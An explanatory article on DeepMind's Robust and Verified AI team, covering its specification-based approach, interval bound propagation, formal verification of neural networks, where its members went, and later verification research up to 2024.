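# What became of DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team, and how Google DeepMind's safety research changed after 2021

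## The team and what it set out to do, 2018 to 2021

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In April 2023 it merged with another division of Google to become Google DeepMind. From about 2018 to 2021, a DeepMind research team under Pushmeet Kohli worked on making neural networks meet written requirements and on proving mathematically that they did. Such proofs are hard because a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the safety research that Google DeepMind publishes today is instead about alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (studying a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its outputs) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks.

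Kohli joined DeepMind in 2017 after nearly 11 years at Microsoft and soon set up a "Safe and Reliable AI" team, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. In March 2019 the team was called the "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract for a 2021 talk by team member Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, credits the "Robust and Verified AI team". By 2023 Kohli was leading a "Responsible and Reliable AI" team. Because the name had changed before, the disappearance of the 2021 name is weak evidence that the work stopped.

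The best record of the team's membership is a March 2019 blog post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019). Its notes list seven members: Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. They also list fourteen contributors from elsewhere in DeepMind, including Rudy Bunel, Timothy Mann, Relja Arandjelović and Alhussein Fawzi. Bunel, Mann and Arandjelović are not listed as members, although they co-authored one of the team's main papers. In 2019 Kohli was already dividing his time between this team and DeepMind's AI for science programme. By February 2026 he was a vice-president of research at the company, according to *AI delivering real-world scientific outcomes* (Shinde, 2026).

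### Bugs and specifications

Kohli and colleagues took their central idea from software engineering, where a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. A specification states precisely how the system's outputs must relate to its inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually train a system on one set of examples and test it on another, which measures average performance. A specification covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that no test contains. The post's examples include stable predictions under small changes to the input, safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, and consistency with the laws of physics.

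One of its illustrations is a photograph of a sloth that an image classifier labelled correctly with more than 99% confidence. When each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier labelled the photograph a race car with equal confidence. Researchers call such a deliberately altered input an adversarial example.

The mathematical version is short. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a paper with six of the seven members among its authors, wrote a specification as the condition

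cᵀz + d ≤ 0 for every input in a set around x₀,

where x₀ is an ordinary input, z is the list of raw scores that the network computes for the possible labels, and c and d encode the requirement. For adversarial robustness the set holds every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by as much as a chosen amount ε. There is one condition for each wrong label: its score minus the score of the right label must never rise above zero. To verify the network is to show that the largest possible value of cᵀz + d over the whole set is still zero or less.

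The 2019 post describes three ways to work towards that, and the team pursued all of them at once.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, the researchers replace random test cases with an "adversary", a procedure that searches for the input on which the system does worst. Kohli and colleagues compared this with red teaming in the software industry, where testers deliberately look for ways to make a system fail, but they also wanted to catch failures that occur without an attacker, for example because the system has generalised badly.

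The team applied the method to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. One technique searched for situations that gave the agent the lowest expected reward. Another trained a second model on the agent's past experience to predict which situations would make it fail, and focused testing on those situations. According to the post, such searches took minutes to find failures that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. In a 3D navigation task, agents that matched human performance on average failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes.

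However, a search that finds no errors is only weak evidence that none exist. According to the post, many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. Gowal and colleagues describe a small network that correctly reads a handwritten "eight". A standard attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to make it misread the image, but an exhaustive search over the same permitted changes found an altered version that the network read as a "two".

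### Training to a specification

It may be possible to bound a network's failures even if they cannot all be found. Kohli explained the idea in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A room contains infinitely many points, he said, but four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose them all. Similarly, a few equations can enclose an infinite set of inputs, and one can follow that enclosure through the network instead of following each input.

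Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way of doing this. It carries a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. For example, a toy network might have two inputs and the output 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ can be anything in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anything in [0.1, 0.3]. The output is smallest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ at its highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when x₁ is at its highest and x₂ at its lowest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Every permitted input therefore gives an output in [0.5, 1.1], which proves that the specification "output above 0" holds for all of them.

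Gowal and colleagues found the same bounds using midpoints and radii, which takes less computation for large layers. The midpoints are multiplied by the weights (2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8) and the radii by the absolute values of the weights (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3), which gives the same interval, 0.8 ± 0.3. Between such layers, a network applies a simple function to each number, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Because that function never decreases as its input increases, one can apply it directly to the two bounds. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

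IBP's bounds can be loose. For example, x₁ − x₁ is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. It subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. IBP therefore cannot prove the specification "output never above 0.1", even though it is true here. This problem occurs throughout real networks because many units in a layer depend on the same inputs, and the bounds can get looser from one layer to the next.

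The 2018 paper reduced the slack in two ways. One was to merge the last layer with the specification before computing any bounds. Suppose the last layer takes a number h in [0.4, 0.6] and gives the right label the score h + 0.1 and a wrong label the score h. The right label always scores 0.1 higher, but the separate intervals for the two scores, [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6], overlap, so the proof fails. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h, and the proof succeeds.

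The other way was to train the network so that its own bounds became tight. The training objective was a weighted sum:

L = κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The worst-case scores use the lower bound for the right label and the upper bound for every other label. Gowal and colleagues began with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lowered κ to one half and raised ε to its target. During training, the network adapted to the crude method used to check it. The experiments showed that ε had to be raised gradually.

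To measure the result they used the verified error rate, the share of test images without a proof that the network gives the right answer under every permitted change. (Verified accuracy is the remainder.)

| Test | Allowed change per pixel (ε) | Best previous verified error | IBP-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
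| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

These figures came from a solver that required a lot of computation. IBP alone gave a similar result on MNIST at 0.3, with 8.21% compared with 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at the smaller change of 2/255, the one setting where an earlier method also produced better networks. IBP was also fast to train with. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for the rival method that provided proofs.

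About two thirds of CIFAR-10 images still had no proof at the larger change. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that the researchers shrank to 64 × 64 pixels, the verified error rate was 93.87% for a change of just 1/255, so only about 6% of images had a guarantee. This was the first proof result on ImageNet better than chance (random guessing would give an error rate of 99.9%). But training for the guarantee made the network much less accurate. It misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images, compared with 48.84% for a network with ordinary training.

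### Formal proof

Training with bounds makes a network easier to verify. Formal verification proves that a trained network meets its specification for every input in the stated set. In principle, it also applies to networks that were not trained to be verified. Exact methods give a definite answer in every case but may have to check an enormous number of possibilities. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver up to ten minutes per image on the small datasets and could not use it on the ImageNet network.

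The team's own approach treated verification as the optimisation problem of finding the largest violation of the specification. It then used duality, which replaces a hard maximisation with an easier problem, any solution of which gives an upper limit on the original maximum. If that limit is zero or lower, no violation exists. The extra constraints exclude parts of the box that IBP would draw. Kohli and colleagues described the method as sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are valid but it cannot prove every true specification. They also thought it could extend to other kinds of network and to requirements beyond robustness. Two years later, the central difficulty was still to find algorithms that are both tight and scalable, according to the 2021 abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the abstract also reports proofs for networks "previously considered out of reach".

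### What the team wanted next

The 2019 post ends with four directions for further work:

1. Learned evaluators and verifiers. As AI systems grow more complex, people will find it harder to design tests and proofs by hand, so AI should help to do it.
2. Public tools. Engineers outside the research community need easy and partly standardised software that exposes a system's likely failures before release.
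3. Specifications beyond small image changes. Tiny pixel changes had been a good testbed, but the team wanted properties that matter directly in the real world.
4. Learned specifications. Correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, so systems should be able to start from a partial human specification and learn the rest from feedback.

Together with adversarial testing, training to a specification and formal proof, these make seven aims to compare with what happened later. The aims depend on proofs to different degrees, but only formal proof requires them. A team could pursue public tools or learned specifications without verifying a network.

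### The long-term safety group

Alongside Kohli's team, DeepMind had a separate "technical AGI safety team", which worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could in principle handle any intellectual task. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that the two were "sister teams" that worked very closely and shared techniques. His team dealt with problems that were already happening, while the other dealt with very hard ones that he expected within a few years. He made the same distinction to TIME in 2023, saying that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been working on safety "from day zero", while Kohli's team addressed the issues that come with deploying machine-learning models in the near term.

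In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme that helps to place the two groups. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same categories. In its definitions, specification means that a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness that it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance that human operators can analyse and understand it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors included Legg and Ortega, had already separated robustness from specification in a set of test environments for learning agents. Each environment had a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A problem was one of specification if the agent's visible reward differed from that measure, and one of robustness if the two agreed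 and the difficulty lay elsewhere.

The two groups therefore used "specification" for different problems. The long-term group was concerned that the stated goal might be the wrong one. Kohli's team mostly assumed the stated goal was correct and asked whether the network met it, so most of its work belongs under robustness and assurance in the 2018 scheme. Kohli was aware of this gap. He said in the interview that in a narrow application the language for stating requirements can be limited too, but a general system could be asked to do anything, "so then what is the language in which you specify it?" The fourth direction in the 2019 post, learning specifications from feedback, was closer to the long-term group's work. The post thanks Jan Leike for his contributions, and his research at DeepMind was on learning what people want an agent to do.

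DeepMind did alignment research from the start, alongside its verification work, and still has an alignment group, led by Rohin Shah, whom Wiblin interviewed in 2026. That leaves the question of what happened to the seven aims while alignment research grew.

DeepMind may have abandoned the team's research programme, so that the papers stopped and nobody there took up the problems. Other teams at Google DeepMind may have absorbed it, keeping its aims or methods under different names. Or people elsewhere, including former members, may have continued it. More than one of these may be true, since the work on formal proof and the work on adversarial testing could have ended differently.

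Kohli's own views would lead one to expect absorption. He told Wiblin and Harris that machine learning and the robustness problem "are not different from each other", and that every practitioner should be asking whether a system is robust. Absorption is also the easiest of the three outcomes to claim on weak evidence, because almost any test of a language model resembles adversarial testing if described loosely enough. A fair check therefore has to look for a stated requirement and a serious attempt either to find the worst case or to prove that there is none.

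## Where the members went

Of the seven members of the Robust and Verified AI team, Kohli is still at DeepMind, Dvijotham left and came back, and Uesato has probably moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. At least three others kept writing papers with former colleagues for years. The team changed gradually, and no single date clearly marks its end.

Professional profiles establish where a few of these people work. The evidence for most of them is author lists, which are less reliable because bibliographies often leave out employers and a paper can appear a year after the work behind it. A member who still publishes with Kohli probably still works for the same company, but outside collaborators also appear on such papers.

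### Kohli and the team's names

Kohli's "initial work" at DeepMind focused on safety, as he told Wiblin and Harris in June 2019, but science then took up a growing part of his job. His speaker profile for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, *Pushmeet Kohli*, gives his title as "Head of Research (AI for Science, Robustness and Reliability)". It introduces him as head of AI for science and mentions his safety research second. The undated profile names his employer as DeepMind rather than Google DeepMind, so it probably predates the April 2023 merger. Later in 2023 he was leading a separate team for each subject. According to TIME's profile, he declined to pick a favourite, but his eyes lit up when he talked about the science.

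His current post is broader. According to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*, a company profile with papers up to 2025, he founded and leads the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, which works on biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. He is also Chief Scientist of Google Cloud. A second company profile, Google's *Pushmeet Kohli*, lists the same two posts. Neither profile mentions a Responsible and Reliable AI team. However, the first attributes SynthID, a system for marking AI-generated content, to Kohli's unit.

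It is unclear when the Google Cloud post began. Business Standard's *India's AI power is in democratising expertise* (1 March 2026) gave only his Google DeepMind title, so the Google Cloud post may be more recent, although news reports often print just one of a person's titles.

The team's names, in order of date, were:

| Date | Name | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 or soon after | Safe and Reliable AI | TIME, looking back in 2023 |
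| March 2019 | Robust and Verified Deep Learning group | Kohli and colleagues |
| June 2019 | Safe and robust AI team | Wiblin and Harris |
| 2021 | Robust and Verified AI team | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Undated, probably before April 2023 | Robustness and Reliability (in Kohli's job title) | Applied Machine Learning Days |
| 2023, after the merger | Responsible and Reliable AI | TIME |
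| 2025 or later | No separate team in Kohli's profile | Google Research |

Some of these names were probably loose descriptions, not official titles. In the 2019 interview, Wiblin referred to the "secure and robust AI team", and Kohli answered with "safe and robust". The interview's reading list also gives the March 2019 post a different title, *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, which is close to the name in the 2021 abstract. "Verified" appears in names from 2019 and 2021, but not in the first name or the 2023 one. The team may have taken up formal proof and later given it less weight, but names this loose are weak evidence for that.

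It is also unclear whether DeepMind ever announced an end to the team. TIME describes a name change but no closure. *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says that Dvijotham co-founded the "robust and verified AI team at DeepMind" but does not mention what happened to it.

### Kohli's withdrawal and the 2023 merger

The team's papers give a better idea of when things changed. Dvijotham's page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography, lists eight conference papers written with Kohli in 2019, eight in 2020 and none from 2021 to March 2025, when the listing ends. Their only joint entry after 2020 is an April 2021 preprint that develops a 2020 verification method and has the same seven authors as the original paper.

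Other members continued the group's original work after Kohli, its founder, had stopped co-authoring its papers. In 2021 four of the seven (Dvijotham, Stanforth, Uesato and Gowal) published a verification paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with Leonard Berrada, Sumanth Dathathri, Rudy Bunel and M. Pawan Kumar.

Kohli kept working with some of the members. In 2023 he published a paper on medical diagnosis with Dvijotham and Stanforth and one on radiology reports with Huang, both listed on Google's research site. Their joint work had moved from proofs about neural networks to the reliability of AI in medicine.

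Gowal's output fell more slowly. ML Anthology's page *Gowal, Sven* lists seven of his papers at machine-learning venues in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, then five in 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and one in 2025. The last listed paper on formal verification is the 2021 NeurIPS paper.

DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group, in April 2023. Kohli's last verification paper with Dvijotham was two years old by then and Gowal's output had already begun to fall, so the merger cannot have started either change. Kohli kept a team for responsible and reliable AI after the merger. The merger may have led to the new name, but TIME gives no date for the renaming, and it is unclear whether any members changed teams at that point.

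The merger may have affected what researchers could publish. In *Career Update*, the software developer Simon Willison attributes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic partly to his frustration with the difficulty of publishing after the merger. Carlini was not one of the seven, but he wrote a paper with Dvijotham on certified robustness in 2022 and another on stealing part of a production language model in 2024. This is only one case, but if others had the same difficulty, a shortage of papers after 2023 would be weaker evidence that the work had stopped.

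### Dvijotham

Before joining DeepMind, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham used mathematical optimisation to analyse how power flows through electricity grids. The team also based its approach to formal proof on optimisation. Between 2022 and 2024 he published on verification, on privacy in machine learning, on how clinicians and AI systems can share decisions, and on human feedback for image generators.

He then moved to ServiceNow, an American business-software company, where he founded an AI security research team. Dvijotham calls the programme "newly established" on his undated home page from that period, *Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham*. The page cites as recent work a paper he and his co-authors released in February 2025, on a method for certifying that a learning algorithm withstands tampering with its training data. He was therefore at ServiceNow in early 2025 or later, and had probably arrived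 not long before.

One of his projects there, "Certifiably Secure AI", sought mathematical guarantees on the worst-case behaviour of AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The DeepMind team had a very similar aim, but these guarantees concerned security and often applied to a learning algorithm or a whole system.

According to MATS, Dvijotham is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he leads work on secure and trustworthy AI agents. The MATS profile is also undated, so his return can be dated only to 2025 or 2026, after the ServiceNow page. His listed focus areas include adversarial robustness, red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations, but not formal verification.

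### Uesato

Jonathan Uesato had worked with Kohli before the team took shape. The first paper on his ML Anthology page, from 2017, is about neural networks that learn to write programs, and Kohli was a co-author. Kohli co-wrote eight of Uesato's eleven conference papers up to 2022, but not the last two. Those were the 2021 verification paper and a 2022 study of how to measure harmful text from language models, which Uesato wrote with Huang, Dathathri, Johannes Welbl and others.

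By 2025 Jonathan Uesato had different co-authors. His dblp page, *Jonathan Uesato*, lists two papers from that year with Jan Leike, who had contributed to the team's 2019 post and now co-leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also co-wrote one of them, on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Uesato therefore probably works at Anthropic, but dblp does not give his employer. It is unclear where he worked in 2023 and 2024.

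### The other members and regular co-authors

The destinations given for the remaining people are only estimates based on author lists. In the table, "probably Google DeepMind" means that the person had worked with the team and later published with Kohli or, in Gowal's case, with three people who were publishing with Kohli that year. The first seven rows list the members named in 2019.

| Person | Role in the team's work | Later employer or group | Main later work | Source |
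|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushmeet Kohli | Founder and head, from 2017 | Google DeepMind throughout; also Google Cloud, 2025 or later | AI for science | Google Research, Google |
| Krishnamurthy Dvijotham | Co-founder | ServiceNow Research, about 2025; then Google DeepMind again | Verification to 2024; security of AI agents | MATS, Dvijotham |
| Jonathan Uesato | Member, 2019 | Probably Anthropic, 2025 | Harmful text, 2022; models' reasoning, 2025 | ML Anthology, dblp |
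| Sven Gowal | Member, 2019 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2024 | Image robustness to 2023; watermarking, 2025 | ML Anthology |
| Chongli Qin | Member, 2019 | Not established | Not established; last paper with Dvijotham in 2020 | dblp |
| Robert Stanforth | Member, 2019 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2023 | Medical AI, 2023; verification to 2024 | Google Research, dblp |
| Po-Sen Huang | Member, 2019 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2023 | Harmful text, 2022; radiology reports, 2023 | ML Anthology, Google Research |
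| Rudy Bunel | Contributor from elsewhere in DeepMind, 2019 | Not established | Verification to 2024 | Kohli and colleagues, dblp |
| Johannes Welbl | Co-author on verifying text models, from 2019 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2023 | Harmful text, 2022; radiology reports, 2023 | dblp, Google Research |
| Taylan Cemgil | Co-author on robustness, from 2019 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2024 | Medical AI, 2023 and 2024 | dblp, Google Research |
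| M. Pawan Kumar | Co-author on verification, from 2020 | Not established | Verification to 2024 | dblp |
| Sumanth Dathathri | Lead author of a 2020 verification paper | Probably Google DeepMind, 2023 | Harmful text, 2022; radiology reports, 2023 | dblp, Google Research |
| Leonard Berrada | Lead author of the 2021 verification paper | Not established | Not established | dblp |
| Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi | Co-author on image robustness, from 2021 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2024 | Image robustness, 2023; medical AI, 2024 | ML Anthology, Google Research |
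| Olivia Wiles | Co-author on image robustness, from 2021 | Probably Google DeepMind, 2024 | Bias in image models and medical AI, 2024 | ML Anthology, Google Research |

Five of the seven members have therefore probably worked at Google DeepMind since the merger: Kohli, Dvijotham, Gowal, Stanforth and Huang. Only Kohli and Dvijotham have profiles that confirm it. Dvijotham left for a time, Uesato has probably left for good, and Qin's later career is unknown. Five of the eight regular co-authors were probably at Google DeepMind in 2023 or 2024, and the other three are unaccounted for. Most of those who can be traced stayed and worked on other problems, so departures do not explain why the team's verification papers became rarer.

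At least four of the fifteen still published on verification after 2021: Dvijotham, Stanforth, Bunel and Kumar. The four released one paper with the researcher Alessandro De Palma in June 2022 and another in May 2024. Dvijotham published a third with different co-authors in August 2024. This count comes from dblp's page for Dvijotham, which would not list a verification paper that Bunel or Berrada, for example, wrote without him.

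## Verification research by team members after 2021

In June 2022 Bunel, Kumar and Stanforth were at DeepMind and Dvijotham was at Google Brain, according to the verification papers the four wrote without Kohli. By May 2024 all four were at Google DeepMind. Work on proofs about neural networks therefore continued inside the company for at least three years after Kohli's last verification paper with Dvijotham.

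### Specifications that involve chance

The team's original specifications described a fixed network and a fixed set of inputs. Many real requirements involve probabilities. The designers of a self-driving car, for example, may have a model of how a pedestrian is likely to move and want a guarantee that a collision is improbable. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, wrote such a requirement as

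ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in a set P₀.

Here p₀ is a probability distribution over inputs, φ(p₀) is the distribution of outputs the network produces from it, and ψ turns the output distribution into a single number, such as the network's average confidence in a label minus the highest confidence allowed. The network may also be random. The experiments covered Bayesian networks, whose weights are probability distributions, and dropout networks, which switch off randomly chosen units each time they run.

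To prove such a statement, the researchers extended the duality method that the team had used since 2018. In a simplified example, suppose a unit's output x is random, always lies between 0 and 1, and averages 0.5, and the goal is an upper limit on the average of e^(−x). A worst-case method uses only the range, so its limit is 1, the value of e^(−x) at x = 0. Adding 0.632x to e^(−x) gives a tighter limit because it also uses the known average of x. The sum e^(−x) + 0.632x never exceeds 1 in this range, so its average cannot exceed 1 either. The added term averages 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316, so the average of e^(−x) is at most 1 − 0.316 = 0.684.

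The added function is called a multiplier. Berrada and colleagues allowed the multiplier at each layer to be any function of that layer's values, whereas the older method allowed only linear functions. They proved that when the specification concerns an average, some choice of multipliers gives the exact answer. Finding that choice is intractable in general, so they used simple functions and accepted somewhat looser bounds.

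Their main test was whether a network reliably has low confidence in images of a kind it never saw in training, even after someone alters them slightly. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. For a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the earlier bounding method guaranteed an AUC of at least 0% and the new one guaranteed at least 29.5%, which is still below the score for guessing. The AUC was 67.4% under the strongest attack they tried, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%.

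Nobody had trained these networks to be verifiable, so verifying them is harder and more useful. But the method works only if every random quantity is bounded, and its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the uncertainty. Berrada and colleagues warned that a poor model could lead people to overestimate a system's reliability in settings where mistakes are catastrophic.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

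The team's 2018 method trained networks directly against the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP), which made them easier to verify but much less accurate on ordinary images. In the main alternative, adversarial training, researchers repeatedly attack the network and train it on the altered inputs. This preserves more accuracy, but it is very hard to prove anything about the resulting networks. Two later papers tried to combine the methods.

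Both relied on branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into smaller cases until it has proved each one or found a counterexample. The splits usually happen at the units that replace negative numbers with zero. If a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the unit is linear and adds no slack to the bounds. For example, if the input could be anywhere in [−0.4, 0.6], the verifier encloses the unit's bent graph in a triangle with area ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Branch and bound handles negative and positive inputs as separate cases, and neither case has any slack at that unit. But each split can double the number of cases, so a proof finishes quickly only if few units need splitting.

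De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, trained networks to be easier to verify with branch-and-bound. Their method, IBP-R, attacks the network during training over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the region to be verified, so that the network learns to be right by a comfortable margin. It also adds a penalty equal to the total area of the triangles, which takes little computation with IBP. The first author, Alessandro De Palma, was then at the University of Oxford.

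For small changes to CIFAR-10 images (2/255 per pixel), IBP-R matched the best previous method of this kind in less than a third of its training time. The researchers then allowed up to 30 minutes for each proof. They also found a way to choose which unit to split next with less computation, which cut the average verification time on that network from 128 to 113 seconds. For larger changes (8/255), IBP-R did worse than methods that train directly against proved bounds, though those methods used much larger networks.

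De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reduced the combination to one adjustable number. Let z be the network's score for the right label minus its score for a wrong one, so that the network is correct when z is positive. An attack finds an altered image with margin z_adv. The true worst case may be lower, because the attack could have missed something. IBP gives a proved lower bound, z_low, and the true worst case cannot be below that. Their method CC-IBP trains the network on a weighted mixture:

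z(α) = (1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_low.

De Palma and colleagues called a loss expressive if it moves continuously, without ever decreasing, from the ordinary adversarial training loss at α = 0 to the pure IBP loss at α = 1. If the margin under attack is 2 and the proved bound is −3, mixing them with α = 0.01 gives 1.95, and the network is treated as nearly safe. With α = 0.5 the mixture is −0.5, and training pushes hard to improve the bound.

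They built two other expressive losses. MTL-IBP averages the attack loss and the bound loss with weight α. Exp-IBP averages their logarithms with the same weight and exponentiates the result. With two labels and the standard loss log(1 + e^(−z)), the example above gives a loss of 0.13 under attack and 3.05 for the bound. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP gives 0.97, MTL-IBP 1.59 and Exp-IBP 0.62. Because the same α gives different losses in the three methods, it has to be tuned separately for each.

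The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. The IBP rows show the best later results for plain IBP that De Palma and colleagues cite from other researchers.

| Allowed change per pixel | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 68.06% | 56.18% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R, 2022 | 78.19% | 61.97% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP, 2023 | 80.09% | 63.78% |
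| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2023 | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| 2/255 | Exp-IBP, 2023 | 80.61% | 61.65% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R, 2022 | 51.43% | 27.87% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP, 2023 | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 2023 | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| 8/255 | Exp-IBP, 2023 | 53.97% | 35.04% |

At 8/255, the team's 2018 network reached 32.04% verified accuracy, so five years of work by several groups added about three points. Most of that gain came from better training recipes for plain IBP, while the expressive losses mainly recovered ordinary accuracy. SortNet, a specialised architecture from other researchers, did better than all of these at 8/255, with 40.39% verified accuracy. Part of the apparent gain at 2/255 came from larger networks. When another group retrained IBP-R on a wider network, the method reached 80.46% ordinary and 62.03% verified accuracy, close to the 2023 figures.

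The improvement was larger on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. For changes of 1/255, Exp-IBP reached 13.30% verified accuracy and 22.73% ordinary accuracy, compared with 6.13% and 15.96% in 2018. Verified accuracy remained far below the accuracy measured by testing networks against attacks. De Palma and colleagues cite a network that withstood the attacks its developers tried on 57.70% of full-size ImageNet pictures, with changes four times as large.

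All these figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose α using the same images on which they reported results. They said they followed this usual practice in the field to keep the comparison fair. In a separate experiment with held-out images, they found that a training loss did not always work better the more closely it approximated the true worst case, contrary to a common assumption. At 2/255 the best network came from a loss that overestimated the worst case (as far as they could compute it), and at 8/255 from one that underestimated it.

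### Working back from outputs to inputs

The papers above start with a set of inputs and bound the outputs. For a robot, it is often more natural to ask the reverse, such as from which positions the controller would steer it into an obstacle. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with INVPROP, a method that computes a region guaranteed to contain every input that leads to a given output. Dvijotham was one of the paper's two senior advisers and its only author from Google DeepMind.

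INVPROP encloses the dangerous inputs with flat cuts. In a toy network that adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, an output of 1.5 or more might count as dangerous. The smallest x₁ a dangerous input can have is 0.5, when x₂ is 1, so the first cut is x₁ ≥ 0.5. By the same argument, the second is x₂ ≥ 0.5. These cuts leave a square with area 0.25, while the dangerous region is a triangle with area 0.125. A third cut, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, removes the excess. For a real network, finding each minimum exactly is intractable, so INVPROP computes a lower limit for it. The resulting region may be too large, but it never omits a dangerous input.

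In this problem the input could be almost anything, and the useful constraint is on the output. Earlier fast methods handled it badly because they passed information only forwards through the network. INVPROP uses the output constraint to tighten the bounds in earlier layers. The bounds in each layer then depend on those in every other layer, so it has to go over the network repeatedly. In one control problem, the repeated passes shrank the computed region by four orders of magnitude.

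On a standard benchmark, with a simple controller for position and velocity, the bounds were more than 2,500 times tighter than those of previous work, and the method ran 2.5 times faster. On a model of a quadrotor drone, they were 257 times tighter. The approach also helps with ordinary robustness proofs, because the verifier can restrict its search to inputs that the network misclassifies. If it proves there are none, the network is robust. With this change, Kotha and colleagues proved more properties on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 units. They built the method into α,β-CROWN, a public verifier developed mostly outside DeepMind.

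Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem underlying this line of work is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult search problem. This fundamentally restricts how far provable methods can scale, so they instead compute regions that are correct with high probability.

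### A network proved correct on its whole task

Robustness is only a partial specification. It requires a classifier's answer to stay the same close to a particular image, but a classifier can be robust at every test image and still be wrong about the next photograph. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising dogs, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show one. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (May 2024), Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues chose a task for which such a formula exists. To their knowledge, theirs were the first neural networks that an automated verifier had proved correct on a precise computational task without human help.

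The task is to recover a list of n numbers, most of them zero, from fewer than n measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the numbers, so the measurements are y = Ax, where x is the unknown list (the "signal") and A is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Because m is smaller than n, infinitely many lists usually fit the same measurements, but there can be just one with only a few non-zero entries. Finding it is hard in general because there are so many possible patterns of non-zero entries.

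Bunel and colleagues assumed that exactly l entries are non-zero and that each of those lies between a minimum ε and 1. Their network takes the measurements and returns one score per entry. A positive score means that the entry is non-zero. Once the pattern is known, solving ordinary linear equations gives the values. The specification has two parts, which must hold for every signal x of this form and every position i:

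- if xᵢ ≥ ε, then scoreᵢ > 0;
- if xᵢ = 0, then scoreᵢ < 0.

For a signal with 50 entries, that makes 100 statements to prove. If all of them hold, the network never makes a mistake on any signal of the stated form, which proving robustness would not guarantee. The result still depends on the specification's assumptions, for example that there is no measurement noise and that signals have no more non-zero entries than expected.

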